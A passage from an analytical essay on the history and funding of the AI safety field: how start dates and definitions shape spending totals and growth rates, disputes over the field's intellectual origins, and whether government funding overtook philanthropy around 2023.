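| 2013 | MIRI's donors | $702,093 spent | Mathematical research | Scope (narrow), purpose, activity, payment |
| 2015 | Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy, through FLI | $6.7 million awarded | 37 grants | All five |
| 2015 | DeepMind, Google and OpenAI | About $0.7 million, estimated | Safety researchers | Scope (narrow), purpose, activity |

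No case of spending before 2005 has a firm amount, so a dataset that includes only payments with known amounts will start in 2005 or later, however its compiler defines AI safety.

Requiring recognition also favours a late date, because most groups need money before they can exist and be seen as one field. A historian who insists on all five criteria therefore largely rules out an early start in advance.

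### How published accounts chose

A headcount of the field from September 2025 lists 70 technical organisations and dates the oldest, MIRI, to 2000. Its growth graphs start only in 2010, and its compiler does not explain why they leave out the first ten years. The curve fitted to the data shows technical staff growing by 21% a year, to about 620 people in 2025.

The published list gives only one staff figure for each organisation. If the graph uses that figure for every year since the organisation was founded, it starts with 50 people in 2010: 10 at MIRI, 10 at FHI and 30 at DeepMind. But FHI had only three or four paid researchers then, none of them hired to work on AI, and Sebastian Farquhar counted no safety spending at DeepMind until 2015. Growing from 50 people to 620 in 15 years means growth of about 18% a year. Leaving out DeepMind's 30 people in 2010 raises the rate to 26%, and starting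 in 2000 with one person, Yudkowsky, gives 29%.

The headcount mostly covers organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, and some university groups. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI objected that many people do safety work without using the label, and put his own centre's technical staff at about 18 rather than the 10 listed. The list also includes Apart Research twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. These errors affect the recent figures more than the starting date, but relying on the label affects both because it excludes early work such as Weld and Etzioni's.

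A genealogy of the field, built from 323 dated events, begins in 2005 with FHI. Its compiler also dates MIRI to 2005, on the grounds that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, turned to AI risk that year. This dates MIRI by a change of purpose but FHI by its founding. Using founding dates for both would put MIRI first, in 2000, and using the dates they turned to AI safety would move FHI to about 2010.

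The genealogy lists only five events from 2005 to 2012, all of them foundings, and records almost no funding before 2014. Its compiler describes the early field as having researchers and a question but no flow of grants. Yet Peter Thiel gave the Singularity Institute $100,000 in 2006, and the institute spent $955,744 in 2011. Most of the genealogy's funding figures come from large funders' announcements and databases, which would explain why it misses individuals who gave to one small charity. Its publication counts start in 2015, so they can't show earlier research either. The compiler does warn that the number of events reflects how much was recorded, and that recent years received far more attention.

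Burden et al. divide the history into three periods by way of thinking: speculation before 2000, formal reasoning about rational agents in the 2000s, and a modern era that begins shortly after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in 2014. They cover only risks comparable to human extinction, which excludes Weld and Etzioni's planner even though it was formal work from the 1990s. For the 2000s they deal mainly with Yudkowsky and Bostrom. This focus is reasonable in a short history of ideas, but it makes the field look more like the work of two people than a history based on salaries would.

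Their modern era differs from the previous one in content as well as size. Researchers began to question whether AI would improve in a sudden leap, whether the first very capable system would be a single general agent, and whether it would pursue a fixed goal. They also took up AI governance, forecasting and the deliberate misuse of AI. Someone dating the field as it is now, rather than its oldest concern, could reasonably start with this era.

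Timelines Wiki used different inclusion rules for different periods. For the years before 2000, it tried to include all the important fiction and scientific speculation, starting with the story, from about 1630 to 1650, of the Golem of Chełm, a clay servant who grows out of control. For later years, it was more selective about commentary but tried to include the launch of every AI safety organisation and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in the area. As a result, the entries shift from ideas to organisations after 2000, and grants become common once Open Philanthropy starts making them. The timeline names Thiel and Jaan Tallinn as key funders from 2000 to 2012, but it had no rule for collecting this earlier funding systematically.

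### The dispute over origins

Researchers also disagree about where the ideas behind AI safety came from. Roytburg and Miller write that the field "originates with philosophers like Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky", and that "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" later turned their concerns into a technical agenda. They present this history as background to their study of papers from 2020 to 2025, not as a finding. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* gives a similar account, in which early concerns became prominent from the mid-2000s and were mostly about hypothetical machines with general intelligence.

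Bo and colleagues trace AI safety and AI ethics back to the ethics of technology, the social study of science, and safety engineering, including Charles Perrow's 1984 work on accidents in complex systems. They think the two fields took formal shape only from the mid-2010s, when organisations were putting AI systems to practical use. But they also credit Bostrom and Yudkowsky with the ideas about human extinction behind early alignment research. They therefore disagree with Roytburg and Miller mostly about whether a field begins with its central worry or with an established body of researchers.

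Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh differ more sharply. They hold that AI safety continues older safety work in other fields, which would mean that Bostrom and Yudkowsky started only one branch of the subject.

Each account is right about part of the field, because research on superintelligence and research on the safety of ordinary software began separately. Efforts such as FLI's competition later brought them together.

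Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres gave a more critical account in 2024, tracing much of AI safety to a group of overlapping movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. They argue that these movements inherited ideas about intelligence from eugenics, the late nineteenth- and early twentieth-century attempt to "improve" populations by controlling who had children. The movements then combined the hope that superintelligence would create a utopia with the fear that it would destroy humanity. When everyone's survival is at stake, harm to one group can seem minor. Silva (2026) draws on this argument in *Whose Safety?* and concludes that the field's neglect of racism against Black people is a result of its origins rather than an oversight.

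Good evidence links AI safety to transhumanism, including the Extropy Institute's mailing list and the conference that the Singularity Institute sponsored in 2004. Timelines Wiki, which is not hostile to the field, also describes the two as closely tied from 2000 to 2012 and separating after that.

A shared interest in intelligence is not enough to establish the link with eugenics. A historian would have to show that particular people took particular ideas from eugenics and that those ideas shaped their research on AI. The account also leaves out much of the field, including Norbert Wiener's 1960 warning, which predates the Extropy Institute, and Weld and Etzioni's work, which came out of research on planning. Even if Gebru and Torres are right about the field's origins, that wouldn't show whether advanced AI is dangerous, though it could help explain which dangers the field chose to study.

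Silva tests this last point on 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers mentioned race, and none made it a central topic.

The second result partly follows from the method. A language model read each paper's title and abstract and put the paper in exactly one class. Research on discrimination was defined as ethics, so a paper mainly about racial bias was unlikely to be classed as safety. That definition doesn't explain why so few safety papers mentioned race at all, although some may have mentioned it in the main text. But a study that starts in 2020 can't show that the cause lies in the field's origins.

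Gebru and Torres's account goes back to the first eugenicists, and Timelines Wiki to seventeenth-century folklore, but neither is a reason to record spending on AI safety research in those periods. A historian of ideas should start with someone like I. J. Good, who was influential but apparently unfunded, while a historian of spending in the broad sense should start with funded work like Weld and Etzioni's.

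### Growth rates

Farquhar's series, which AI Impacts published, rises from $1.75 million in 2014 to $6.56 million in 2016. The yearly growth rate is

(6.56 / 1.75)^(1/2) − 1 = 0.94,

or 94%.

The Singularity Institute's 2005 return is its earliest with a usable spending figure, about $72,000 for programmes. The earliest reliable total is $644,669, for 2010. The table compares Farquhar's 2016 total with these figures and with the institute's 2004 appeal.

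| Starting point | Amount | Multiple by 2016 | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farquhar's total for 2014 | $1,750,000 | 3.7 | 94% |
| Institute's total spending in 2010 | $644,669 | 10 | 47% |
| Institute's programmes in 2005 | $72,000 | 91 | 51% |
| Institute's appeal in 2004 | $20,000 | 328 | 62% |

An earlier start makes the overall increase look much larger and the yearly growth much slower. Spending grew unusually fast in Farquhar's two years, so they are a poor guide to the field's long-run growth. The earlier rows are rough because the 2005 and 2010 figures leave out FHI and nobody has confirmed that the 2004 appeal succeeded. Adding £80,000 for FHI's work on AI in 2010 would lower the growth rate from that year to about 43%.

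The choice of which activities to count can affect the growth rate as much as the starting date does. The Singularity Institute spent somewhere between $116,000 and $296,000 on research in 2011, and Farquhar's figure for technical safety work in 2016 is $4.66 million. Those figures give growth of between 74% and 109% a year. Comparing the institute's whole budget for 2011 with Farquhar's whole total for 2016 gives 47% a year.

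According to the genealogy, Open Philanthropy awarded $1.19 million in grants for technical safety in 2015, $6.56 million in 2016 and $43.2 million in 2017. Farquhar's 2016 total for the whole field is also $6.56 million, apparently by coincidence, but it measures spending rather than awards. Open Philanthropy awarded the new Berkeley centre $5.6 million that year, to last two years, while Farquhar thought the centre spent only $50,000 in 2016. Most of the increase in 2017 came from a $30 million grant to OpenAI. Open Philanthropy's awards grew sixfold a year from 2015 to 2017, but safety research cannot have grown nearly that fast.

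Starting with the public grants of the 1990s requires a guess, because their amounts are unknown. If the American and British governments spent $200,000 on AI safety in the broad sense in 1994, growth from there to Farquhar's $6.56 million would be about 17% a year. It would be about 25% if they spent $50,000 and 9% if they spent $1 million.

Those calculations use the broad sense for 1994 and the narrow sense for 2016. A fair comparison would add the verification, control and reliability research that Farquhar left out. If that brought the 2016 total to $100 million, growth from $200,000 would be 33% a year instead of 17%. Both totals are invented, but they show that using a broad definition only for the early years can roughly halve the growth rate.

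### Spending before 2014

Farquhar's totals for 2014 to 2016 add up to $11.59 million. Earlier spending was smaller, but it was not close to zero.

The Singularity Institute's tax returns show spending of $3.6 million from 2010 to 2013. For earlier years, income is the best available guide to spending. The institute took in at most $0.5 million from 2000 to 2004, if 2001 was similar to the years around it. Known income was about $0.56 million for 2005 to 2007, and Kaj Sotala's comparison of the institute with FHI gives $0.63 million for 2009. The figure for 2008 is missing, but the midpoint between 2007 and 2009 is $0.48 million. Together, these figures put the institute's total before 2014 at about $5.8 million.

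FHI's contribution is harder to estimate. A generous figure would be £80,000 a year for AI from 2008 to 2010 and £250,000 a year from 2011 to 2013, for a total of £990,000, or about $1.5 million.

| What counts as spending before 2014 | Amount | Compared with 2014 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Genealogy's records | About $0 | 0% |
| Singularity Institute's spending, 2010 to 2013 | $3.6 million | 31% |
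| Institute's estimated total and FHI's work on AI | $7.3 million | 63% |
| Estimated research at both | $2.8 million to $3.8 million | 24% to 33% |

The last row assumes that research made up between 12% and 31% of the Singularity Institute's spending until 2012, as it did in 2011, and all of its spending in 2013. The share may have been higher in the early years, when the institute was little more than Yudkowsky and a few volunteers. Farquhar's $11.59 million also includes some outreach and other non-research work, so the true percentages for research are probably somewhat higher.

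On these estimates, a series that starts in 2014 leaves out more than a third of what the two institutes and their successors in Farquhar's list had spent by the end of 2016. The omission hardly matters for the total by 2026, because the missing $7.3 million is about 1% of the $763.6 million in grants and government programmes that the genealogy records.

Counting public grants from before 2000 could raise total spending before 2014 above the $11.59 million spent from 2014 to 2016. The earlier total would need another $4.3 million to match the later one. That is less than $290,000 a year over the 15 years from 1985 to 1999, which a few university groups could easily have spent. But a consistent count would also include similar engineering research from 2014 to 2016, which would raise the later total too, probably by much more.

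### Government funding since 2023

The genealogy concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023. In the narrow sense, governments certainly became important funders then. Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI models in April 2023 and turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute that November. The United States announced its own institute the same month.

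*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) lists seven jurisdictions that had such an institute by October 2024. Britain's institute had £100 million to last until 2030, the American one had $10 million for 2024 and 2025, and Canada's had 50 million Canadian dollars. Funding for the Japanese and French institutes was unclear.

Whether governments overtook philanthropy depends on how the British money is dated. In 2023, Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million on AI safety and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes mostly Tallinn's money, spent about $30 million, for a total of about $76 million. The government figures below include the British money, converted at $1.25 to the pound, and $10 million from the National Science Foundation.

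| How the British money is counted | Government funding in 2023 | The two largest philanthropic funders |
|---|---|---|
| All £100 million in 2023 | $135 million | $76 million |
| £50 million a year | $73 million | $76 million |
| £100 million spread evenly from 2023 to 2030 | $26 million | $76 million |

Governments are clearly ahead of philanthropists in 2023 only if we count the whole British commitment in the year it was announced. The middle row uses a later estimate of the institute's yearly budget, which is almost certainly too high for 2023 because the taskforce existed for only part of that year. So in 2023 governments probably announced more money than philanthropists gave, but spent less. Philanthropists are still ahead in the genealogy's cumulative figures, with about $415 million in itemised grants compared with $339 million from governments.

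An overview of AI safety funding, updated in January 2025, gives the opposite impression for 2024. It lists $111.2 million for the year, of which only $10 million, or 9%, comes from a government body. The table omits the British institute, and adding £50 million for it would raise the government share to about 42%.

Some of the government money also paid for work other than research. Araujo and colleagues identify research, standards and international cooperation as the main functions of the first institutes. The European Union's AI Office also regulates the whole European market for AI. Araujo and colleagues put its set-up funding at €46.5 million, whereas the genealogy includes only about €9 million. The smaller figure may be closer to what the office spends on safety work, but a total for government spending depends heavily on which parts of a public body are included.

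Singapore raises the same problem as the Singularity Institute. Its government provided $37 million in 2022 to set up a Digital Trust Centre, which became the country's AI safety institute in 2024. This funding does not meet the purpose criterion because the centre did not yet have that role. Counting it would move Singapore's start to 2022, before the British taskforce.

It is also doubtful that governments overtook philanthropy in funding AI safety in the broad sense, because they may have been the larger funders all along. The National Science Foundation was already funding Weld and Etzioni by 1994, and it now spends about $1 billion a year on computer science research. If 8% of that went to making AI systems reliable, secure or easier to check, it would exceed what Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund spent on AI safety in 2023. A third of one per cent of a budget that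 size would have exceeded Farquhar's total for the field in 2015, which was $3.28 million. Nobody has established what share actually went to such work in either year.
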